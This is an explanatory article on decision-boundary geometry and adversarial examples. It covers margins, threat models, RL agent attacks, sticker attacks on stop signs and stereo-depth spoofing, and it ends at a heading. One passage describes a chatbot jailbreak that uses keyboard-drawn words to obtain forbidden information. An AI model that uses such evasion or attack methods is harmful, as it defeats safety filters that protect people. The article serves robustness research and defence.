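# Well-formed decision boundaries as a defence against adversarial attacks

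## What is a decision boundary, and when is it well formed?

A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two options score equally in a system that must pick one of them. For example, a boundary may separate the images a classifier labels "stop sign" from those it labels "speed limit", or the inputs that make a driving system brake from those that make it continue. An input close to the boundary needs only a small change to cross it, and someone who wants the system to choose wrongly can make that change on purpose. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Some defences try to recognise altered inputs as they arrive, while defences that concern decision boundaries modify the system itself so that small alterations rarely change its choice.

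A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and gives it one of a fixed set of labels. A policy takes a situation and picks an action. Both usually work in the same two steps: compute a score f_i(x) for every option i, then pick the option with the highest score. In a neural network these raw scores are called logits, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities or "confidence". Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define the boundary between options i and j as the set of inputs where the two scores tie:

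B_ij = { x : f_i(x) = f_j(x) }

Some of these ties don't affect the choice, because a third option outscores both i and j. But if we start from an input where i has the highest score and move until i first ties with another option, that tie is always for the highest score, because i was ahead of every other option until then. Moving slightly past the tie changes the choice.

A decision depends only on the differences between scores. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds AI agents, points out that adding the same constant to every action's score in a situation does not change the policy.

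The boundaries divide the input space into regions, one or more for each option. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, describes an optimal policy as a tiling of all possible situations, in which each tile has one action and no two tiles overlap. In a simple stock-keeping problem, the tiling might have a single border, a stock level below which the shop reorders and above which it waits. A neural network's boundaries are harder to visualise. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, so the input space has 3,072 dimensions. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) treats the boundaries in such a space as surfaces with one dimension fewer than the space.

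Because the system always picks the class with the highest score, it assigns a class to every point in that space. The number of possible 32-by-32 colour images has more than 7,000 digits, and nearly all of those images are random noise. A training set contains perhaps 50,000 of them. The boundaries also extend through the rest of the space, including random noise and photographs of objects that belong to none of the classes, where no training example determined their position.

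### Two kinds of margin

The word "margin" describes how far an input is from the boundary. It commonly means either the gap between the winning score and the runner-up, or the length of the smallest change to the input that produces a tie. Elsayed and colleagues warn that the two are "very different". The score gap is easy to read off any network. The distance is what protects against an attacker, because attackers change the input rather than the scores, but computing it exactly for deep networks takes too much computation to be practical. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists a further variant, distance measured in the network's internal representation of the input. From here on, "margin" means distance in input space unless stated otherwise.

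A linear example shows the difference. Suppose an input has two coordinates, and the system picks option A when the score

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

is positive and option B when it is negative. The weights are w = (3, 4), the offset is b = −5, and s is the score of A minus the score of B. The boundary is the straight line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. At the input x = (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the system picks A with a score gap of 8.

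The distance from x to the line depends on how one measures a change. With ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest path runs directly opposite to the weights. Each unit moved in that direction lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the attacker needs 8/5 = 1.6 units to bring the score from 8 to zero, arriving at (2.04, −0.28). If instead each coordinate may change by up to t, the attacker lowers both by t and the score falls by 3t + 4t = 7t. It reaches zero at t = 8/7 ≈ 1.14, near the point (1.86, −0.14).

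Each way of measuring is a *norm*, a rule that assigns a size to a change. The Euclidean or ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, regardless of how many coordinates change. For the same input and boundary, the margin is 1.6 in the ℓ₂ norm and 1.14 in the ℓ∞ norm, so a margin means little unless the norm is stated.

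Multiplying all the weights and the offset by ten raises the score at x from 8 to 80 but leaves the boundary and the margin of 1.6 unchanged. Under the softmax, a gap of 8 already gives 99.97% confidence, and a gap of 80 gives confidence indistinguishable from 100%. An input very close to a boundary can therefore still be classified with high confidence, if the scores change steeply enough between the input and the boundary.

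Elsayed and colleagues give the general version of the calculation:

distance ≈ |f_i(x) − f_j(x)| ÷ ‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖

The gradient, ∇, is the list of rates at which a score changes as each coordinate changes. The denominator uses the dual of the norm that limits the attacker. The ℓ₂ norm is its own dual, which gave the 5 above, and the dual of ℓ∞ is the sum of absolute values, which gave the 7. The formula is exact for a linear system, but for a deep network it uses a linear approximation of the scores around x, so its accuracy depends on how close that approximation is.

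### From maximum margins to evasion attacks

Machine learning had a theory of margins well before researchers worried about adversarial images. The support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and Corinna Cortes popularised in the 1990s, chooses the straight boundary that separates two classes with the greatest distance to the nearest training example. Researchers mainly hoped that a wide margin would improve accuracy on new data, and for these machines the link between the two is well understood; *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* notes that deep networks still lack a comparable theoretical foundation. Attacks have a separate history, which Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace back to spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen word changes would get a message past a linear filter while leaving it readable. For a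 time researchers hoped that curved boundaries would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov could get only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear support vector machine, but, as Biggio and Roli point out, their attack suited linear systems. The same year Biggio's group used the gradient of the classifier's score to evade both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues also found that neural networks could be fooled, in work that circulated in 2013 and was published at a conference in 2014. They wanted to see what image networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change that would flip a label. They expected the background or the object to be visibly altered, but the changes were almost invisible.

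### Attackers, budgets and accuracies

Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. An adversarial example for a natural input x is an input x′ that the system gets wrong and that differs from x by at most ε, the perturbation budget, in a stated norm. In the linear example, an attacker with a budget of 1.5 succeeds if the budget is measured in ℓ∞ but fails if it is measured in ℓ₂.

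The definition also applies to policies if "wrong label" is replaced with "worse action". *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) reports that in some video games, changing many different screens in a single shared direction pushes a learned policy across a boundary towards one particular action, although the policy would otherwise have acted in various ways on those screens.

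A budget is one part of a *threat model*, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. An attacker may want any error at all or one specific error, such as malware that passes as harmless. The two standard assumptions about the attacker's knowledge are full access to the model and its parameters ("white-box") and the ability to send queries and see the answers ("black-box"). The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds a range of intermediate "gray-box" cases, for instance an attacker who knows the network's design but not its parameters. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume full access because, as in cryptography, a defence that depends on keeping its method secret fails once the method leaks.

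Limiting changes to a small size in a fixed norm makes attacks easier to model, but few real attackers would keep to that limit. Someone who disguises malware needs the program to keep working and does not care how many bytes change. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-based threat model is highly limited, but they defend it by arguing that a system that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. That seems right, and it also means that good results under this threat model show only that a system meets a minimum standard of robustness.

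Three percentages summarise how well a system performs. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under every change within the attacker's budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing this exactly is intractable in general, so evaluators run attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have caused more errors. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any successful change within the budget. For the same model and budget, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a proof may fail to cover inputs that are in fact safe.

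RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every submitted model. Its usual budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes, is 8/255 in ℓ∞. This means that each colour value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, may shift by up to eight steps. In the snapshot that Croce and colleagues published, the leading entry, from March 2021, had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The model therefore classified about a quarter of the test images correctly but had a decision boundary within eight steps of them. The test settings have barely changed since. *VanillaBench* (2026), which studies how much clean accuracy robust models lose, uses 98 leaderboard entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, 20 for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, 38 for the hundred-class CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 30 for the larger photographs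 of ImageNet at 4/255.

Each of those two CIFAR-10 budgets allows changes that the other forbids. Shifting all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 is within the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ₂ size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ₂ budget of 0.5. An ℓ₂ attacker can change a single colour value by 0.5, which exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

### What "well formed" means

"Well formed" is not an established technical term. As a working definition, a decision boundary is well formed if it matches the true distinction between the options, is far from ordinary inputs, curves little near them, puts equivalent inputs on the same side, and does not lead to confident decisions on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers mostly study these properties separately. Improving one can worsen another, and the evidence that they matter is stronger for some than for others.

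A wide margin around a decision boundary helps only if the boundary is in the right place. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compares a model's boundary with that of an idealised "oracle", which gives every input the label people would give it. If the model's boundary is too close to an input, a small change can alter the model's label while the correct label remains the same, which is the familiar adversarial example. If the boundary is too far away, the model can keep its original label after the correct one has changed. For example, changing 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 can make it a 5 to any human reader, but a model trained to disregard changes of that size still labels it 3.

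The group tested this on a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. They altered digits within the budget and asked people to label the results. When the researchers made the changes by hand, people gave 88% of the altered digits a different label, and the model agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. With automated changes, it agreed 60% of the time. The proof was correct, but the budget was larger than the real distance between some digits, so the model was guaranteed to label some altered digits wrongly.

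The problem is less pressing for photographs at present, because 8/255 is about 0.03, a small fraction of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues expect it to appear there too once models withstand larger changes. They also prove that constructing a distance measure that always respects the true labels is, in general, as hard as the classification task itself. Any single ε for a whole dataset is too small for some inputs and possibly too large for others.

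Subject to that limit, distance from the boundary has the clearest benefit. If the nearest boundary is farther from an input than the attacker's budget, measured in the attacker's norm, no attack within that budget can succeed on that input. The guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs. A system can have a comfortable average margin and still leave many inputs exposed, which is why the accuracies above are calculated input by input.

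The case for low curvature is more indirect. The linear formula gives the right distance near a flat boundary, but where the boundary bends sharply, a spike can reach towards an input from a direction the formula does not account for. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature at boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 test images, both in ordinary networks and in networks that had undergone adversarial training, that is, training on inputs altered to make the current model fail. The adversarially trained networks had flatter and more distant boundaries. But at every boundary point they examined, the surface curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, so "flat" is a matter of degree. Bogdan Georgiev, Lukas Franken and Mayukh Mukherjee had earlier found, however, that robust networks also have locally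 sharp, jagged boundaries. Their method, described in the Lamarr Institute's *Robust or vulnerable*, sends out randomly moving particles from an input and counts how many hit the boundary. The findings are compatible if adversarial training makes boundaries flatter without making them smooth everywhere. Still, low curvature looks least like a requirement of the five properties, and it may be partly a by-product of whatever creates the distance.

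No norm captures whether a model treats equivalent inputs equally. NIST cites an attack on chatbots that block a forbidden word in plain English but supply the harmful information when the user draws the same word with keyboard characters. The two requests mean the same thing but are far apart as strings of text, so a wide margin around the plain version does not protect against the drawn one. In a similar case from commercial use, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using any optimisation. Such edits can change many pixels while a human reader still sees the same fake login page.

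The remaining property concerns regions of the input space that training never reached. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks made of ReLU units, common components that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided cells, and inside each cell every score is a linear function of the input. If almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually enters a cell that extends to infinity and stays there. The scores then grow at different constant rates, so the gap between them widens without limit and confidence in one option tends to 100%. In the earlier two-coordinate system, the score at (1, 1) is 2, which gives a confidence of 88%. At (10, 10) the score is 65 and the confidence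 is almost exactly 100%, even if no training example was anywhere near that point.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values cannot grow without limit, although Hein and colleagues found that ordinary image networks can also assign very high confidence to noise. Not every kind of classifier becomes so confident far from its training data. In older radial basis function networks, scores fade with distance from the training examples, so the confidence far from all of them spreads almost evenly over the options. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class to a ReLU network can have a similar effect. Far from the data, the extra class outscores all the original ones, which gives the network a boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

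## Why does separation between options matter for systems that act?

An image classifier and a driving system both pick the option with the highest score, but the driving system's choice controls a car. Suppose the system brakes hard whenever its estimated chance of an obstacle exceeds a threshold. A small increase in the estimate can then stop a car that would otherwise have kept its speed. If the system instead braked in proportion to its estimate, the same increase would only make it brake slightly harder.

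Designers can't always replace a choice with a graded response, because many choices have no sensible middle option. A car can pass a fallen tree on the left or on the right, but the average of those two routes goes through the tree. There has to be a boundary between the inputs that send the car left and those that send it right, and near that boundary a tiny change in the input can switch the car to the other route. Collision-avoidance systems that tell pilots to climb or descend have the same problem.

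*Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) points out that camera-based vehicles and robots feed the output of perception directly into planning and control, with little or no human oversight, so later stages can amplify an early error. But a driving system makes a new choice many times a second, so one wrong label in one video frame may have no effect. An error does harm if it lasts long enough, or if it comes when the car has no time to recover.

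### The value gap

How much an attacker gains by flipping a choice depends on what is at stake. Let Q(x, a) be the expected outcome if a system takes action a in situation x and acts well afterwards. The *value gap* is the difference between the two best actions:

Δ(x) = Q(x, best action) − Q(x, next best action)

If an attacker pushes the system from its best action to its next best for a single step, the expected loss is Δ(x). Δ is zero when two routes to the same destination take equally long, so the attacker gains nothing by switching the car from one to the other, however close the input is to the boundary. Repeated switching can still cause a loss, because changing course has worse consequences as the car nears the fork, and Δ grows. Δ is very large when the choice is between braking and continuing with a pedestrian ahead.

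If a system scores actions by their expected outcomes and its estimates are correct, the value gap is zero at the decision boundary, because the system is indifferent between the actions at that point. But an attacker changes only the input, not the situation, so the pedestrian is still there. The dangerous case is an input close to the boundary when the real situation has a large value gap. Both quantities therefore matter, because the margin determines how hard it is to flip the choice and the value gap determines how much harm the flip does.

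### When one mistake costs more than the other

Suppose that hitting an obstacle costs 1,000, a needless stop costs 10, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of an obstacle is p, continuing has an expected cost of 1,000p and braking has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). The system should brake when

10(1 − p) < 1,000p, which means p > 10/1,010 ≈ 1%.

The value gap at any p is the difference between the two costs, |1,010p − 10|. It is zero at the threshold, 10 when the road is certainly clear, and 899 when the probability of an obstacle is 90%.

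*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule. If correct decisions cause no loss, the probability threshold for acting is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses from a false alarm and a miss. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two losses. When they differ, it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

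Standard learning methods minimise errors, which implies a 50% threshold when there are two options. A driving system built that way would keep driving at a 40% chance of an obstacle, accepting an expected loss of 400 to avoid one of 6. Elkan recommends training the classifier as usual and then applying the right threshold to its probability estimates. This works only if the estimates are accurate at low probabilities, which is a serious condition because softmax confidence is often unreliable. If the true chance of an obstacle is 2% and the system estimates 0.5%, it drives on when it should brake.

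Lowering the threshold for braking has a drawback, because it moves the boundary into the region that used to mean "continue". In the linear example from earlier, let option A be "brake" and option B "continue", with s the score of A minus the score of B. Under the softmax, a 50% probability corresponds to s = 0, and a probability of 10/1,010, or odds of 1 to 100, corresponds to s = −ln 100 ≈ −4.6. The weight vector has length 5, so lowering the threshold from 50% to 10/1,010 moves the boundary 4.6/5 = 0.92 units.

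| Input | Score gap s | ℓ₂ margin at a 50% threshold | ℓ₂ margin at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 8 | 1.60 | 2.52 |
| Clear road | −8 | 1.60 | 0.68 |

At the old threshold, an attacker with an ℓ₂ budget of 1 could not flip either input. The new threshold makes the obstacle input harder to flip, but the same attacker can now make the car stop on a clear road. Moving the threshold away from one input moves it closer to the other. To make both errors harder to provoke, designers have to increase the separation between the two kinds of input.

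With these values, the trade is still worthwhile at up to 100 needless stops per collision prevented. But the harm from a needless stop varies. In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the computer scientist Sara Rampazzi notes that unexpected hard braking can endanger the vehicles behind. If heavy traffic raises the harm from 10 to 100, the right threshold rises to 100/1,100, or about 9%, so no single boundary position suits both empty and busy roads. Some systems can make the choice less stark with a cautious default such as slowing down.

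Uber's engineers faced this trade-off with no attacker involved. Two measures that reduced needless stops in the company's self-driving cars delayed a necessary one in 2018, when a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. KQED quotes US accident investigators as saying that the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and that its predictions of her path varied. Fortune (2018) reports that the system detected the need for emergency braking 1.3 seconds before impact, but that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". Uber's own software also used "action suppression", which held back planned braking for one second in case the alarm was false. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax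 Attitude* notes that braking at that point could still have softened the impact.

### Choosing the moment

Because the value gap changes from moment to moment, an attacker who can track it needs fewer attacks. In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters little while the ball is far away but loses the point when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested how much this timing helps an attacker. They trained agents to play five Atari games using two standard methods, DQN and A3C. Earlier work had altered every frame that an agent received. Lin and colleagues altered a frame only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another, and then pushed it towards its least preferred action. No change exceeded 0.007 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255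 steps in an ordinary image.

On average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the agents' rewards as much as attacking every time step. In the Pong example, a change at a critical moment made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball, while a change at a non-critical moment had no effect on the score.

The attack's trigger was the probability the agent gave to its most preferred action minus the probability it gave to its least preferred, which is slightly different from the value gap. If a situation offers two good actions and one terrible one, this number is large even though the value gap between the two best actions is close to zero. Comparing the best action with the worst is more relevant for an attacker who can choose which wrong action to cause. The value gap gives only the smallest loss from a wrong choice, so a defender who relies on it alone will underestimate the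 possible loss in some situations.

The Pong agent was also confident close to a decision boundary. Its preference was strongest at the moments when the attack did the most damage, yet a barely visible change to the input still reversed it.

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents into particular game situations through a series of wrong moves. This worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games over fewer than 40 steps. It worked less well in the other two, where several randomly moving enemies made the future hard to predict. Losses from successive wrong choices add up, so a system can get into serious trouble even if the value gap at each step is small.

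These experiments favoured the attacker. The agents were small by today's standards, and the attacker had full access to them and could edit each frame digitally. On a road, an attacker usually has to change something the camera will see from many distances and angles.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

The best-known physical test is by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Their classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a video taken from a moving car. It had labelled every frame of the unaltered sign correctly.

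The camera recorded the sign and its stickers accurately, and people could still read the word "stop", but the classifier put the image on the wrong side of its decision boundary. Some photographs were only just over the boundary. For one taken from five feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, the classifier gave 37% to the speed limit and 31% to "stop". A boundary farther from ordinary stop signs could have prevented errors like that one.

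The result is weaker evidence about actual cars, because Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves, had full access to it, and cropped the images by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they cropped less carefully, the rate at which they got the label they wanted fell to an average of 70%. A driving system also has to find the sign in the scene first, using a component called a detector. A reply the same year stated its finding in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues then reported that an improved version of their attack did fool a detector.

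Commercial systems were harder to attack, but some attacks still worked. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced three published methods for hiding signs, including the one from Eykholt's group, and tested them on four car models from popular brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against public models and hoped that the effect would carry over. Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack ever worked. Both succeeded in all three trials, and both involved stop signs and the same car model. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The tests were done in sunshine on a rooftop car park at 5 miles per hour, so they don't show how the cars would perform in rain or at normal speeds.

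One likely reason for the low rate is that three of the four car models kept a detected sign in memory until the car had passed it, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes the car register a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the car has five independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and the attack has a 50% chance of succeeding each time. The attacker then has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of hiding a real sign throughout, but about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting a false one accepted.

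As in the braking example, a design that makes signs harder to miss also makes false signs easier to plant, this time because the system remembers signs over time. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars. But for one of the three methods, they used measurements on six research models to estimate the effect of such a memory, and got success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one.

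### When the measurement is wrong

Other attacks change what the system measures, so it chooses wrongly even if every boundary is in the right place. A stereo camera, for example, estimates distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side. The nearer the point, the more its position differs between the pictures. A repeating pattern, such as the slats of a fence, has several plausible matches, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance.

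In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed that attackers can use this to control the distance a system computes. With one popular commercial camera, the researchers made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In a test with a real vehicle, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework, and in simulation the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h. The defences they tried did not stop it. The University of Florida adds that ordinary repeating patterns can cause the same errors without an attacker.

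Moving the boundary between braking and continuing would not solve this. Suppose a car has to brake for anything within 20 metres. If its readings can be 20 metres too long, it has to brake at every reading up to 40 metres to be safe. But if they can also be 12 metres too short, it may then brake for a vehicle 52 metres away. The braking decision was correct for the estimated distance, so the fix belongs in the distance estimate. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a fix that uses the similarity scores of possible matches to detect and suppress false depths. This case also involves a near-tie, but it is between candidate matches and occurs before the system considers whether to brake.

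Xing, Cao and colleagues had earlier found in *DepthVanish* that plainly repeated textures misled stereo systems in digital tests but worked poorly as physical patches. In the newer study, simple repeating patterns caused large errors with real cameras, so the failure of one kind of patch was weak evidence of safety. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) also produced false depths in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, using patterns designed to blend a vehicle into its surroundings.

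The survey by Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes many more attacks on driving perception, and they differ in how much a better boundary could help. In one experiment, sunlight from a mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. That is a boundary crossing, although the change to the image is much larger than standard tests allow. Other attacks corrupt the measurement, such as laser signals that create false points in a lidar scan, the map of distances that a car builds from reflected light. Fake pedestrians on electronic displays can cause emergency braking, but they fit neither description well. The camera records the display accurately and the classifier is right that it shows a person, but the system also needs to know that the person is only a picture.

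Comparing several sensors can expose a false measurement, depending on when the system combines them. Gupta and Passerone explain that if a system merges raw data or internal features early, a disturbance in one sensor can spread into the shared representation. If the system first draws a separate conclusion from each sensor, it can check those conclusions against each other, though it may lose some of the benefit of interpreting the data together. Stereo cameras have to combine their two views to estimate distance. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) found that contaminating the cover of one camera corrupted this estimate even though the other camera's view was clean. In the study's daytime tests, two countermeasures left roughly 30% to 45% of the error in place.

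## Why do vulnerable regions lie so close to ordinary inputs?

The attacks on stop signs and Atari screens worked because a decision boundary was already close to the input. Random changes of the same size rarely cross such a boundary. A linear score is enough to show that this difference between adversarial and random changes comes from the number of dimensions.

Suppose a system adds up the 3,072 values of a small colour image, each multiplied by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. To lower the score, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but they all push the same way:

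aligned changes: 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the effects cancel. The typical size of what is left grows only with the square root of the number of values:

random changes: √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The aligned changes are 55 times as effective as random ones, although every value changes by the same amount. If the image has a score of 0.5, the attacker needs little more than half the budget to flip the choice. A random change would need 29 times its typical effect to do the same, so no realistic amount of random testing would reveal the problem.

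*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) found that training on random noise gave little protection against adversarial attacks. On handwritten digits, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 made an ordinary network misclassify 89.4% of the images. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images only reduced the error rate to 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%.

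### How a classifier can look stable

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a general version of the result. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance d from an input with n dimensions, and a tester draws random changes from a ball of radius r around the input. The chance that any one of them crosses the boundary is at most

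½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

With 3,072 dimensions, the limit is about one in ten million even if the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary.

The theory also shows how a classifier can be accurate and apparently stable, yet easy to attack. For example, two classes might each be spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, with the centres only 0.1 apart. In three dimensions the balls overlap almost completely, and no classifier could do much better than guessing. In 10,000 dimensions, a point's position along any single direction typically differs from the centre's by only about 0.01. A plane halfway between the centres is 0.05 from each, so it classifies more than 99.999% of points correctly. But nearly every point is only about 0.05 from the plane. A shift of length 0.1 straight towards the plane therefore flips more than 99.999% of the points, while a random shift of up to that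 length gives a wrong answer less than once in 10,000 tries.

If the typical distance to the boundary shrank towards zero as the number of dimensions grew, random noise would expose the weakness, so the problem is harder to detect with a small margin than with none.

Sutton and colleagues tested this on networks that each separated two CIFAR-10 classes. Their median accuracy on test images was 95.8%, but a gradient-based attack fooled them on 90% of the images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random changes to each of these vulnerable images. When the changes could be up to twice as large as the successful attack, at least one fooled the network for 0.17% of the images. The share rose to 2.6% at up to five times the size and 41% at up to ten times. On ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 values each, random changes up to ten times as large fooled one network on only 2.5% of vulnerable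 images and another on 1.4%.

The 41% is much higher than a flat boundary would produce. If each try had a one in ten million chance of success, 2,000 tries should succeed for about one image in 5,000. Either the attack missed the nearest part of the boundary, or the boundary bends towards the images in places.

### Pockets, linearity and tilt

The arithmetic explains why a nearby boundary stays hidden, but not why it is nearby. Szegedy's group suggested that errors lie in tiny pockets, which are so rare that a test set almost never hits one but so densely scattered that every image is close to one. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random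 is almost certainly irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. However, this doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause. Neural networks consist largely of components that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Small changes to many pixels should then add up much as they do in the linear example. If the average size of a weight is m and each of n values changes by ε, the score shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of values. If so, a single step, computed from the gradient at the original image, should often be enough to cause an error. They attacked the digits this way, and a similar step with a budget of 0.1 produced 87% errors on a version of CIFAR-10.

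Tanay and Griffin object that the score also grows with the number of dimensions, so the ratio between the score and the attacker's effect on it need not change. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. The larger images had about 50 times as many pixels, but the changes needed to fool the classifier were just as visible.

They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise and weights the whole right half equally. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, and at that point people could not tell the class either. These images have 10,000 dimensions, so high dimension and linearity are not enough to bring the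 boundary close to the images.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests a strict form of the linear explanation, in which an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear cell of the network. The two lay in different cells, and moving in the attack direction crossed more cell boundaries than moving in a random one, which rules out the strict form. A network can still be roughly linear over a short distance if its slopes change little from cell to cell, and the success of single-step attacks suggests this is often so.

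Tanay and Griffin argue that vulnerable regions lie close to ordinary inputs because decision boundaries are tilted. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary that tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary still separates the classes almost as well as before, but it passes much closer to each image.

Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in a direction that separates the classes and a variance of one millionth in another direction. An upright boundary is perpendicular to the first direction. Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° away from upright changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points, so accuracy on ordinary data would hardly change. But the distance from a typical point to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the tilt. For a point one unit from the upright boundary, this distance falls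 from 0.99 to 0.16.

Some tilt improves accuracy, because a direction with little variation can still carry information about the class. Tanay and Griffin distinguish this from useless tilt, which comes from fitting chance patterns in the training data. In their experiments with linear classifiers, stronger regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions, reduced the tilt. They don't prove that deep networks behave the same way. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing tilt along directions of low variance. This would explain why the changes needed to fool adversarially trained networks look more like real image content.

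Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) show in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* that, among locally linear models whose offsets are limited relative to their weights, the boundary is farthest from a training image when the scores vary only along the direction of that image. This is the opposite of a harmful tilt, because an attacker would have to fade the whole image and could not exploit a pattern unrelated to its content.

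Adi Shamir and colleagues have proposed a related explanation called the dimpled manifold model. In this model, natural images lie on a thin sheet within the input space, and the decision boundary runs close alongside it, with shallow dents that put each training image on the correct side. As with tilting, the shortest path across the boundary leads off the sheet, in a direction in which natural images hardly vary.

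### Errors in noise

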